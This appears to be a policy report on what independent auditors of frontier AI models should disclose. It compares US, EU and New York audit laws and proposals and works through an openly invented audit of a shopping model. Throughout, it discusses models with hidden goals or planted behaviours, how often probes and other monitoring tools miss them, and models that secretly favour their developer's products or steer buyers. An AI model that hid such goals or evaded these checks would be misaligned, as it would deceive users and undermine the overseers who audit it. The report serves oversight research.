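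NetChoice also criticised a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, but the engrossed text of the act contains neither.

Auditors already have general standards for examining subjects other than financial accounts, and they are used to checking companies' internal controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act used one such standard, ISAE 3000. An Illinois auditor could use the same standard to check whether a developer followed its own framework. The standard lists ways to gather evidence, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure, but it doesn't specify how many prompts are enough or what share of hidden behaviours a tool should catch.

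An auditor in Illinois should therefore name the standard it used and say which technical judgements that standard didn't cover. Readers would learn very little from "We followed generally accepted auditing standards" about how the auditor assessed a test for dangerous abilities.

### What the developer may redact

Illinois requires the developer, not the auditor, to post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows.

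The act doesn't specifically protect the description of the method from redaction. A developer could replace a paragraph on how a probe works with "trade secret". The act doesn't give the auditor a right to object or to tell readers whether the missing text affects the conclusion.

The state government sees little more than the public does. The developer sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and may make the same redactions if they ask for access to the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. If the state obtains a full copy or the auditor's working papers, they are exempt from public-records requests.

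Developers may want to redact much of an audit report. The law firm Cooley warns clients that a report could show regulators where controls are weak and could be used as evidence in lawsuits.

An auditor can limit the damage from redactions by describing its methods in separate paragraphs from the developer's secrets. The developer has a reason to remove a whole paragraph if it includes details of the model's architecture, but will find it much harder to justify removing one that gives only a probe's error rate. Before starting, the auditor can also negotiate the right to publish one sentence on whether the redactions change the conclusions.

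### Europe's audit rules for large platforms

The most detailed rules on audit reports come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law on online platforms. It requires annual independent audits of platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. Most of these are social networks and shops, but *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the EU added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026. A service's first audit period starts four months after the EU notifies it, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so ChatGPT's first report should be due around December 2027. The audit will cover OpenAI's duties under the DSA, such as assessing risks to users, and may not examine the model's internals.

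The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out what the auditor must report for each legal duty:

- the criteria for judging compliance, and the materiality threshold, which is how large an error or deviation must be to affect the conclusion;
- every test the auditor planned before starting, and any later changes to the plan;
- an analysis of the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion;
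- the reasons for the size of each sample and the way the auditor chose it;
- the reasons for any failure to reach a conclusion.

The report must also include each team member's role, a declaration of interests, the contract with the platform, and the documentation and results of any tests. The template has a space for inherent limitations, but filling it in is optional.

Publishing the original test plan along with any changes protects readers in much the same way as registering a medical study in advance.

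The regulation divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and the duty. Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct an error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it. The regulation gives no formula, but financial auditors often multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

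Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious problem would arise without checks, and a 40% chance that the company's checks would fail to catch it. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor needs a detection risk of no more than 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. In an audit of a model, detection risk is one minus the sensitivity of the auditor's tools. The best tool in AuditBench found 58% of planted behaviours, which gives a detection risk of 42% and an audit risk of 8.4%.

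The formula counts only missed problems, not false alarms, and the first two figures are usually guesses. Still, using it would require an AI auditor to state how often its tools miss problems. The regulation does not require this, because the auditor can describe the risks in words such as "low". It requires "reasonable" assurance, which it defines as high but not absolute, without giving a number. Its introductory text mentions a margin of error for samples, but only as an example of what auditors could report.

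Redaction works differently from Illinois. A platform can remove confidential information from the published report, but the European Commission receives the full version.

### What the published European audits disclosed

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024, and the reports contained much less about method than the regulation seems to call for. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and sometimes added Facebook's own definition of a vague term. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so the platform was helping to set the standard for its own audit.

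The same firm's report on YouTube said it gave no "form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in reports on other platforms. These statements are honest, but they exclude from the assurance what many readers would care about most.

Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell children from adults, but didn't explain how they had checked this or give an accuracy figure. KPMG admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period on whether users could change what TikTok's algorithm recommends. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting figures.

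If auditors and platforms learn from this that candour leads to bad results, future reports will disclose less. The regulation offers a way to avoid this. An auditor should give a negative conclusion only when it is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule, and if it lacks enough evidence, it should explain why it couldn't reach a conclusion. AI auditors should also keep these two results separate. But the comparison covers only four reports, and Solarova and colleagues couldn't see the confidential annexes, which may contain more detail.

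Auditors also declined to reach conclusions on many of the most disputed duties. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel argues that the law doesn't allow this.

By contrast, the consulting firm FTI gave conclusions on X's duties that were under investigation, some of them negative, and was more open about its methods. For example, it used specific readability tests to judge whether X's terms of service were clear, and it stated the benchmark. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X didn't carry out FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing risks to society. For the next audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. The timing suggests that X preferred a more cautious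 auditor, though changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. When a developer changes auditors, the new auditor should say so and list any of the previous auditor's findings that remain unresolved.

The second round of reports was somewhat better organised. BDO's report on X (2025) has an appendix on test procedures and sampling. KPMG, which audits several of the platforms, compared 23 reports in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and found that most now included a table of conclusions for each duty. Some also had a table of testing methods, but others didn't consistently say how the auditor had tested each duty. The share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, which could reflect better compliance, gentler auditing or both.

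Overall opinions are hard to compare because a one-word result doesn't show the reason for it. One negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative, and 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion. X had no negative conclusions on individual duties, but KPMG reports that X's overall opinion was negative because of the number of ongoing investigations. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of investigations.

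The third round of Digital Services Act risk reports has just appeared. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and have built a tool that lets AI assistants search them. Their length is a warning for AI auditors, because a reader can read hundreds of pages without learning how accurate a test was.

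### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply with them. Signing the code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

Developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer is exempt if it has already shown the model to be as safe as an accepted one, or if it couldn't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code goes further than the Illinois act on access. Its examples of adequate access include activations and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

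The code is less specific about the evaluators' own reports and doesn't list what they must contain. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, attaching any available reports from outside evaluators or explaining why there were none. The developer's report also has to include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Outside auditors could easily do the same, and random examples would show readers typical results, not just the most striking ones. The public may see only a summary of the developer's report.

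### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 takes the opposite approach to Illinois, fixing the calculation and leaving the auditor little to decide. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most-selected group

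If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The summary must also give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown.

Publishing the number of applicants helps because the ratio alone can mislead. A tool that selected 4 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men has a ratio of 0.8, and so does one that selected 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. In the small sample, selecting one more woman would have removed the gap. The law doesn't require a margin of error, but readers can work one out from the counts. The summary doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees or discriminates by age or disability, because the required calculation leaves these out.

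A fixed format helps only if employers publish the audits. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders often can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

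### The laws compared

Fixed measures like New York City's make reports easy to compare, but they suit only narrow questions with an agreed calculation. Nobody has an equivalent of the impact ratio for hidden goals or deception. The European rules on test plans, samples and audit risk are a better model for those questions, provided that the auditor quantifies the risks. Congress is considering bills on evaluating frontier models, but none has become law.

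The table shows what each law or code requires an auditor's report, or its published summary, to contain. An auditor can disclose more, subject to its contract and the developer's redactions.

| Law or code | Method | Assumptions | Coverage | Error rates | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, with no set level of detail | No | Only the nature of the information reviewed | No | Yes, for the people involved |
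| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, including planned tests and later changes | Partly, through the criteria and materiality threshold | Yes, including reasons for each sample | Partly, through the analysis of audit risk, but no figures | Yes, with the contract attached |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | No set contents for the evaluator's report | No | No | No | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The city fixes the main calculation | No | Yes, the data source and number of applicants | No | The auditor must be independent, but the summary need not discuss it |
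| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |

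## What bills, the White House accord and voluntary standards would add

Most proposals for new rules on AI audits focus on who may examine a frontier model and who can stop its release, and much less on what the auditor must write down. These questions are connected because whoever approves an auditor's methods can also require the auditor to explain them.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes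 sure the company fixes any problems.

Because of the word "or", an evaluator who tests a model for a week without seeing the company's records would apparently satisfy the accord, and so would an auditor who reads the records without prompting the model. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a published report or an account of the auditor's methods, so customers may learn only that an audit took place. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

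Stan reports that each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

This order is awkward for auditors, because one who signs a contract in December may have to agree on its scope a month before the company finishes the standards for its controls. Since the company also writes those standards, the auditor should include them in the report. Readers learn little from "the controls met the company's standards" if the standards are secret.

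The main criticism of the accord is that it doesn't define who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, the head of Schellman, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and limits, and have their own work reviewed. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if accreditation became the norm, but the accord does have these gaps.

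Another working auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. For now, the accord leaves the rules to its signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies that need audits would be writing the audit standards.

### The FRONTIER Act

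Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The July text would create two separate examinations (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

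The first is an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor, who doesn't need a licence, checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The required contents of the report closely match those in Illinois, including "the methodology of the audit", with no level of detail specified. The developer may redact the published report to protect its trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms". These redactions could cover a description of how the auditor tested a safeguard. If the developer redacts anything it publishes, it must send an unredacted copy to the regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

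The second examination goes further. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which needs a federal licence. The IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer did what it promised. It reports at least every six months, and the regulator and the developer receive the report at the same time. This makes it harder for the developer to soften a draft before the regulator sees it. The report must describe:

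- the scope of the assessment, the period it covers, the materials reviewed and the methods used;
- any limitations on the IVO's ability to assess the developer's framework, including any material limits on scope, access or information;
- any failures or weaknesses the IVO found, and the corrective actions it recommends.

The lead assessor must also certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information.

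None of these items covers a tool's assumptions or error rates. An IVO could argue that a probe's low sensitivity is a limitation on its ability to assess the developer, and so belongs in the report, but a less candid IVO could list only the documents it didn't see. The certification is probably the better safeguard, because an IVO would find it hard to claim that nothing material is missing if it had knowingly left out that its main tool missed 14 of 20 planted behaviours in a trial.

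### How an evaluator would get and keep a licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it intends to use, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The regulator could issue a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Act doesn't name any audit methods itself, but the regulator would set minimum requirements for assessments and could take advice from expert panels.

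An auditor could therefore choose between a probe and an NLA, but would have to defend the choice to the regulator, which could refuse it. The regulator would receive the plan, but the licensing provisions don't require anyone to publish it, so a customer reading an IVO's report would have to rely on the report's description of the methods.

The regulator would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, if it departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if the models it verified turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could defend itself on the last ground by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This defence rewards IVOs for disclosing weaknesses, but it also gives them a reason to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder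 to find.

The scope is also limited to catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An IVO wouldn't have to look for smaller harms, such as invented citations.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first report might not come until the end of 2028. The licensing rules would be due by the end of June 2027, and even if the regulator licensed the first IVO on the same day, the largest developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one.

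Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version still relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, which the July version did not.

### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

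Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a federal licence for an advanced model before releasing it. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company released them or used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies, but they could use a bad probe as easily as private evaluators could. If they published only a decision to allow or block a model, the public would learn less about their methods than it does from METR's reports today.

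Hashim and colleagues compare these bills by who tests models and who can stop a release. They do not mention anything that either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act would require an evaluator to disclose.

Anthropic's bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026, takes the opposite approach to licensing. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois audit requirement, so auditors could lose the few disclosure duties they already have.

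Hashim says the draft improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

| Proposal | Who examines | Licence for evaluators | Who sets the methods | What the evaluator must disclose |
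|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | No | Nobody yet; the companies plan to agree on standards | No contents reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), compliance audit | A third party the developer hires | No, but it must show competence | The auditor, following "generally accepted" approaches | Methodology, information reviewed, staff and conflicts of interest |
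| FRONTIER Act (July text), assessment | An IVO the developer hires | Yes | The IVO proposes them; the regulator approves them and sets minimum requirements | Scope, period, materials, methods, limitations and weaknesses found |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Not reported; models need approval | A new regulator would set up the testing system | No items reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Not applicable | The government | No items reported |
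| Anthropic's draft | Third-party evaluators | No; they certify themselves | The evaluators | No items reported |

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Voluntary documents can be more demanding than the bills because no legislature has to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column gives invented examples of roughly what an auditor could claim at each level.

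| Level | What the auditor does | Status | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines one system | The best of current practice; the recommended starting point for frontier AI | "If the company's description of this model is accurate, its filters blocked 96% of our attacks." |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | "We checked the company's main safety claims against its internal records." |
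| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible | "Our conclusions cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally." |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | "The company did not hide anything that would change our conclusions." |

The levels would stop an auditor from presenting a week of queries as a full investigation. They would also show readers which assumptions an audit still relies on. An AAL-1 conclusion, for example, could be wrong because the company described its model inaccurately.

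But a high assurance level wouldn't show that the auditor's tools work. AAL-4 rules out deception by the company, not deception by the model. An honest company could open every record and still have a model with a hidden goal that neither the company nor the auditor can detect. An auditor should therefore state the assurance level and the tools' error rates separately.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, which none of the bills is known to require. They also want reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Error rates aren't on that list, though an auditor could include them under the reasoning. To protect independence, they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. Standard contract terms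 would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that test AI models or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, and their organisations would benefit if developers had to commission more of it.

### Guidance from governments and developers

The institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have given the most practical detail. Their July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests in which a program, often a language model, grades another model's answers.

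Evaluators should write down the purpose of a test before running it, define what they are measuring and note what they have left out. If they adjust the prompts or the scoring, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. For example, an auditor whose judge model had graded 2,000 replies could have people regrade a random 200 and report how often the model and the people disagreed, and whether the model's grades were higher or lower.

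The guide also distinguishes consistent scoring from consistent prompting, which auditors often confuse. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts sometimes need to differ. If a prompt works well on one model and poorly on another, using it on both would show which model suits the prompt rather than which is more capable. An auditor who tailors prompts should disclose how much effort went into each model, because ten hours of tuning for one and ten minutes for the other could by itself produce a gap in their scores.

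The guide mainly covers capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and the use of existing tests. It leaves out how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and advice on building new evaluations. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, where an auditor can most easily overstate a finding. An auditor who uses a probe to look for deception can use the guide's advice on keeping records, but the guide doesn't cover probes.

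The network based its guide partly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. It takes three principles for test design from that draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and the cost should be reasonable. The second principle gives auditors a reason to disclose how their prompts differ from ordinary traffic. The network also points out that the EU code of practice requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the conclusion applies outside the test) and reproducibility (repeating the test gives similar results).

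Developers have also written guidance, including the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments and OpenAI's account of its external testing. Companies that would face the audits are behind both documents, so the advice is better evidence of what developers will accept than of what readers need. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

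### Whether early standards would freeze bad methods

Many people who want better audits still worry about setting standards too soon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Ziosi (2026) writes that acting early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. California responded by requiring developers to disclose evidence first, so that later rules could build on it.

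The short history of audit tools supports this worry. If legislators had responded to the March 2025 auditing game by requiring every auditor to use a sparse autoencoder, they would have mandated a tool that gave the investigators in AuditBench little help a year later.

The worry applies much less to disclosure. A law that instead required auditors to state how often their main tool found planted behaviours would have worked equally well in both years. Readers would have seen the tool's weakness as soon as auditors tested it on harder models. Medical researchers who follow STARD already report a test's sensitivity, and STARD does not prescribe which test to use.

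### Who should set the standards

A legislature could require auditors by law to disclose a short list of items, such as the exact claim being audited, the access they had, what the audit covered, its error rates and the payments they received. Every auditor would have to follow the same list, so a developer couldn't avoid it by choosing a less candid auditor. The burden would be small, because an auditor who hasn't measured something could write "not tested". Readers could also see at once which reports left something out.

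But a legal list of required disclosures can't specify everything readers need to interpret a number. Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour in the test models, so if the law required a rate without specifying the models, auditors could choose the easiest ones. If it named the models, auditors and developers could soon tune their tools to them. Someone would have to keep replacing the test models, which legislatures are too slow to do.

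Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. It could update a reporting template every few months and inspect the work behind a sample of reports. It could also keep a private collection of models with planted behaviours and test each audit team on them, which no single auditor could credibly do for itself.

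Such a body would need independent experts, who are scarce. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. If the body hired from this small group of experts, it could end up protecting the developers or the established audit firms. If it endorsed a bad method, every auditor would make the same mistake.

Supporters of market practice argue that competition would improve methods faster than any committee. Fathom, which came up with the idea of independent verification organisations, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal, and that the science needed for serious oversight is still far off. If nobody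 yet knows the best way to audit a model, letting several firms try different methods could be the quickest way to find out. Commercial schemes are already appearing. Desai describes one that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

Competition improves audit quality only if buyers can recognise it. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million and catches 80% of serious faults, while a quick one costs $300,000 and catches 30%. If both let a developer call its model "independently audited", a developer that only wants the label will choose the quick one.

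An insurer can tell the two audits apart only if it has their error rates, and with them it would choose differently. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the insurer $500 million, and developers fix whatever the auditor finds, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.7 × $500 million, or $17.5 million, after the quick audit and $5 million after the thorough one. The insurer should be willing to pay the extra $1.7 million to save $12.5 million.

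A market for audits therefore depends on disclosure, and disclosures are comparable only if someone keeps the test cases up to date. A sensible division would put a few disclosure items in law, have an oversight body maintain the template and the test models, and let auditors choose their own tools. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would already allow much of this, because the regulator could add error rates to its minimum requirements for assessments without going back to Congress. The Commerce Department could never do so under Anthropic's draft.

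## A disclosure statement filled in

Suppose a company wants to build a shopping assistant on another firm's model, and that firm also sells phones and laptops. The company would want to know whether the model secretly favours its developer's products when it gives buying advice. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to worry. It reports that models tend to associate their own developer and its chief executive with positive words more strongly than they do rivals. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. Neither study shows that a model secretly promotes its developer's products, so an auditor would have to test for that.

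### The invented statement

The audit below is invented, including the model, the companies and every figure. The last column shows whether the Illinois law, SB 315, would require each line in an audit report. A full statement would also give settings such as the probe's threshold.

| Line | What the auditor wrote | Required in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does version 3.1 of the model secretly favour its developer's products when it gives buying advice? We counted a reply as biased if it recommended the developer's product when a rival's suited the buyer better. | Partly, as "methodology" |
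| Access | We had ten working days, and could query the model and read its activations. We tested the model without web search, and did not test the developer's shopping app. | Partly, as "methodology" and the nature of the information reviewed |
| People | The appendix names our three auditors. None has a financial interest in the developer. The lead auditor has signed the report. | Yes |
| Payment | The developer chose us and paid our fee, which is 12% of our income this year and does not depend on the result. | No |
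| Probe's assumption | We trained the probe on replies in which we had told the model to favour the developer's products. We assume that secret favouritism looks similar at layer 40. | No |
| NLA's assumption | We assume that a thought about favouring the developer would appear at layer 54, and that the NLA would put it into words. | No |
| Coverage of prompts | We sent 2,000 prompts, all in English. They covered 400 product comparisons, each worded five ways. A rival's product was clearly better in every comparison. | No |
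| Coverage of activations | The probe read the last token of each reply at layer 40 of 80, and we averaged its scores. The NLA read 50 random tokens in each of 200 transcripts. | No |
| Error rate, prompts | Every reply recommended a product, and none was biased. The true rate on prompts like ours could be up to 0.15%, or 0.75% if rewording a comparison makes no difference. | No |
| Error rate, probe | The probe did not flag the model. In our own trial on versions of an open model, it flagged 16 of 20 with planted favouritism and 3 of 60 without. We then retrained it for this model and have not measured its accuracy again. | No |
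| Error rate, NLA | Descriptions from 2 of the 200 transcripts mentioned the developer's sales. We checked 300 claims against the transcripts, and 60 were false. We left out 200 more that the transcripts neither supported nor contradicted. | No |
| Conclusion | We saw no biased advice in 2,000 English prompts where a rival's product was clearly better. The probe's clear result is about a fifth as likely for a model with planted favouritism as for one without. We consider this limited evidence that the model does not secretly favour its developer's products. We cannot comment on other languages or on the shopping app. | No; the act requires a finding on compliance instead |
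| Check of the method | A second firm, which we paid, reran 200 of the prompts and reached the same verdict on all of them. It did not examine the probe or the NLA. | No |
| Withheld by the developer | The developer removed one paragraph, about the product reviews in the model's training data, as a trade secret. Our conclusion does not rely on it. | Yes, except the last sentence |
| Withheld by us | We have not published the prompts, because developers could train on them. The second firm has seen them all. | No |

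The Illinois General Assembly's act would not require this audit, because the act concerns catastrophic risk, not shopping advice. The last column shows what the same auditor would have to include in a report that the act does cover.

In the act, "disclosure statement" also means a form that large developers must file with the state from January 2027, listing their owners, offices and contacts.

### The order in which to check it

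A reader should first check what question the audit asked and what access the auditor had, because accurate results don't help if they answer a different question from the reader's. The company plans to build its own assistant, so a test of the model alone suits it fairly well. The same test would be much less useful to someone who uses the developer's shopping app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical queries, moments apart, to ChatGPT's website and to its API, the connection that software developers use. On average, the two shared only 12.0% of the source websites they displayed. The website and the API may have used different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the API alone. Still, the company should test again if it adds web search to its assistant.

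The reader should next check whether the prompts could have revealed the bias, which is the audit's weakest point. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models had near-total preferences for certain brands when products were otherwise identical, but that the preferences disappeared when the products differed in quality. That study covered brands in general, but a model could easily treat its developer's products the same way. In this audit, a rival's product was clearly better in every comparison, so the auditor may have tested only the cases where favouritism is least likely to appear.

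Counting biased recommendations can also miss subtler steering through questions. An assistant could ask a buyer mainly about features on which the developer's product excels, then give honest advice based on the answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions did. Real chatbots have many chances to do this. Those studied by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the buyer a question in 82–97% of replies that recommended a product. The invented auditor scored only the recommendations, so the audit couldn't detect this kind of steering.

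The company could cheaply commission a better test. The auditor would write 400 comparisons between two products with identical specifications and put the developer's name on a randomly chosen product in each pair. A model with no preference would choose the developer's product about 200 times, and more than 220 times in only about 2% of such tests.

For error rates, the auditor gives full counts for the probe and names the trial they came from. That trial used versions of a different model, and the auditor has since retrained the probe, so nobody knows how accurate it is on the audited model. If the trial's figures still hold, a reader who began by thinking favouritism was 50% likely should now think it 17% likely. If the retrained probe catches only 40% of cases instead of 80%, with no more false alarms, the reader should still think it 39% likely.

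The NLA's 20% rate of false claims can't be compared directly with the 76–93% that Lek and colleagues found for four released NLAs, because the auditor left out claims that the transcripts neither supported nor contradicted. Bazzani and Mossing similarly leave out claims that their judge can't check. By Lek and colleagues' method, which counts such claims, the auditor's rate would be (60 + 200)/500, or 52%.

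The NLA could still be useful even at 52%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description with false claims can help a monitor choose between rival accounts, as long as its true claims are the ones that distinguish them. The two mentions of the developer's sales don't clearly distinguish them, because a conversation about shopping may bring up sales anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The invented auditor should have reported how often the NLA mentions a company's sales when the developer makes none of the products being discussed.

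The auditor's claim about the 2,000 prompts is accurate, but its conclusion that the model "does not secretly favour its developer's products" is too broad, because the auditor never tested cases where a competing product was equally good. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in English, the model rarely or never recommends its developer's product over a clearly better one.

Payment, outside checks and redactions come last. They help a reader decide how far to trust the auditor's account, which matters only if the account, if true, would answer the question. Here, the second firm reran the auditor's prompts, so its agreement is no evidence that they were the right prompts. The redacted paragraph contains no test results, but it could matter to the company. If the product reviews in the training data came from the developer's own shop, they would be a plausible source of bias. The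 company could ask the developer where the reviews came from without seeing the whole paragraph.

### Three defects that show on the page

Readers need some knowledge of the subject to see what is wrong with the prompts in this audit, but anyone who knows what to look for can see other defects. The faulty sentences below are also invented.

> Our probe is 91% accurate.

The auditor gives an error rate without naming the test set. The rate is correct for the trial in the statement, where the probe classified 73 of 80 models correctly. But 60 of those models had no planted favouritism, so a useless probe that cleared every model would have been 75% accurate.

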